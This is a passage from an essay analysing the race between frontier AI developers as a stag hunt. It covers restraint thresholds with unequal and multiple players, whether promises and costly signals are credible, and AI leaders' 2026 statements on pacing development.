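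Mutual restraint becomes risk dominant when x² exceeds the product of the two y's, which is about 207. This happens once abundance, A, passes 88, compared with 160 for equal players. But at A = 88, x is 14.4, so the laggard's threshold is one third and the leader's is two thirds. A leader that puts the laggard's chance of restraint at 60 percent should therefore race. The leader's threshold falls below one half only once A passes 376.

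A bigger lead makes the test even easier to pass, and less informative. If the leader would win 95 percent of joint races, restraint is risk dominant without any abundance, yet the leader must be 77 percent confident that the other player will restrain before doing so itself. On van Damme and Carlsson's assumptions, both players would restrain despite that high threshold, since their proof covers unequal players. Without those assumptions, the leader's threshold is the main concern.

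All this assumes that the laggard gets half of the abundance under joint restraint. Equal terms leave the leader hesitant, and it might refuse them as too generous. If the laggard instead got only 20 percent, to match its chances in a race, it would do better to break the agreement and race alone once A passed 40. It would then race whatever it expected the leader to do.

### More than two developers

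Frontier AI has more than two developers. Suppose a developer faces four rivals, a single racer is enough to spoil restraint for everyone, and the threshold p* is 0.5. The developer then needs to believe there is at least an even chance that all four will restrain. If the rivals decide independently, it must be about 84 percent confident in each, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. Even with a threshold of 0.10, it would need about 56 percent confidence in each.

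Independence is a strong assumption. If all four rivals are subject to the same law, or tend to follow the same leader, their choices will be correlated, and a developer might need little more than 50 percent confidence in each rival's restraint to have 50 percent confidence that all four will hold back. Common rules have this advantage regardless of how much wealth they create. Fewer rivals may also matter than it seems, because a developer too far behind to win can race without doing the others much harm.

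One half may not be the right benchmark with more than two players. Van Damme and Carlsson compare four theories of how players choose between equilibria. All four give a cut-off of one half for two players, but the cut-offs differ with three or more. The table applies their formulas to the case where everybody has to restrain, and shows how low p*, the required belief that all the others will restrain, must be for each theory to select restraint.

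| Theory | 2 developers | 3 developers | 5 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product of losses (Güth) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Risk dominance (Harsanyi and Selten) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Private uncertainty (van Damme and Carlsson) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Resistance (Güth and Kalkofen) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The figures in the third row are one divided by the number of developers. A developer at the cut-off has no idea how its estimate ranks among the others, so with five developers there is a one in five chance that all the other estimates fall on the restraining side.

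I would not rely on any single row. Later work by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, shows that there is still a unique outcome with more players and more options, but that it may depend on fine details of the errors in players' information. Three of the four theories do agree on the direction, though. If abundance has lowered p* to 0.45 in a contest among five developers, those three theories would still select racing.

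### Promises from a player that gains either way

Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, argues that in some stag hunts, rivals who have too little confidence in each other to cooperate can't fix this by promising to hold back. His example has R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0. A player who intends to cooperate wants the other to cooperate, but so does a player who intends to play safe, who gets 8 if the other cooperates and 7 otherwise. Both would make the same promise, so the other player can't learn from it which of the two they are facing.

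A racer has a reason to make a false promise of restraint only if T is greater than P, meaning that it does better against a restrained rival than against another racer.

Clark and colleagues tested the argument with two games that differed in whether a player who meant to play safe gained from the other's cooperation. In both, the players announced their intentions at the same time and then chose freely. Players who announced cooperation carried it out 87 percent of the time in the game without this gain and 45 percent of the time in the game with it. Communication raised the share of pairs reaching the better equilibrium from 2 to 70 percent in the game without the gain, but only from 5.5 to 18.5 percent in the other.

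Promises worked much better in another experiment. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) let only one player in each pair send a message, in games where that player gained from the other's cooperation whether or not they cooperated themselves. The thresholds ran from two thirds to seven eighths, so cooperation was far from risk dominant. Even so, 86 percent of pairs reached the better equilibrium. Without messages, players cooperated less than half the time, and cooperation became rarer over time. Aumann's logic is sound, but it evidently doesn't describe how most people respond to a promise.

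Charness also found two limits to this trust. When the sender had to choose an action before writing the message, play came closer to what Aumann predicts. This is a little worrying for AI, because a company may have ordered its chips and planned its training runs long before its chief executive talks about restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised cooperation 79 percent of the time but kept the promise only 12 percent of the time. A promise seems to work only if x is positive, because then a player who expects the other to believe it would rather keep it.

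In the linear capture model with equal players, the gain from deceiving a rival, T − P, equals y. With w = 0.5, it stays at 18 at any level of abundance. With w = 0.6, it rises from 18 with no abundance to 27 at A = 100 and 108 at A = 1,000, and x turns negative once A passes 250. Abundance that a winner can capture therefore makes a false promise more rewarding and eventually removes any reason for a sincere one.

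A visible sacrifice can be more convincing than words. Suppose a player can make a sacrifice of size k, and that this would turn a rival that was certain to race into one that was certain to restrain. A player set on racing would make the sacrifice only if k were less than T − P, which is y. A player that meant to restrain would accept any k up to R − P, which is x + y. So only a player that meant to restrain would make a sacrifice between y and x + y, a range of width x.

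| Abundance, A | Convincing sacrifices with w = 0.5 | Convincing sacrifices with w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 to 28 | 18 to 28 |
| 100 | 18 to 33 | 27 to 33 |
| 1,000 | 18 to 78 | none |

When the abundance will be shared whoever wins, greater wealth makes honest signals easier to send. When the winner can take somewhat more than half, the sacrifice has to be larger to convince anyone, and at some point no sacrifice is both convincing and worth making. (This assumes that the sacrifice costs both kinds of player the same. An act that hurts a racer more, such as giving up the computers it would race with, works better.)

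### What AI leaders said in 2026

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a question at the World Economic Forum about a hypothetical case. If he could be certain that all his competitors would stop as well, would he call for a pause? He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh take the exchange to suggest that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals do too.

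The question sets p at 1, since it asks what Hassabis would do if he *knew* the others would pause. On a generous reading, his answer means that R is greater than T, which makes the game a stag hunt with a threshold below 1, but that threshold could be 0.3 or 0.95. His answer may not show even that, because advocating a pause is not the same as pausing. Amodei's preference for a world in which everyone slows down is even weaker evidence that R is greater than T, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to a joint race. His remark about enforcement is the only part of the exchange that concerns p, and it gives little reason to expect p to be high.

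In September 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

Aumann's argument applies to all of these statements. A company that planned to race would want its rivals to slow down, so its chief executive could sincerely welcome the idea. The experiments suggest that such statements still carry some information if x is positive. Public statements may carry a little more than anonymous laboratory messages, because a chief executive who changes position has to explain why to employees and regulators. But the supporters all lead American firms, so their statements are not evidence of what Chinese developers would do, which a developer that needs everyone's restraint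 also has to judge.

Critics of pacing warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. If a coordinated slowdown did protect incumbents from new competitors, it would raise R for those companies and give them a selfish reason to keep to it, even though this extra motive might seem to make their statements less credible. Restraint among the leading firms would then be slightly more stable, but consumers would be worse off.

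Costly acts would be better evidence than statements, but they need careful interpretation. A company that delays a product loses revenue, but by the algebra above, that loss can distinguish it from a racer only if it exceeds what a racer would gain from being believed. If companies expect a winner to capture a large part of the future economy, a few months of lost sales may be far too small. A company might also hold back a model because it isn't yet safe or reliable enough to sell, while intending to race again as soon as it has fixed the problem.

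A delayed release doesn't show that development has slowed, because a company can keep improving its internal systems unseen, as in the hidden-progress version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. To verify restraint, a rival or an inspector would have to see training runs and internal capabilities.

Those who want a slowdown seem to agree that the tools for one are not yet adequate. The "Pacing the frontier" letter, which has more than 1,300 signatories, urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. Such tools would raise p directly by letting each side see what the other is doing, and lower p* by shortening the time a breach stays hidden.
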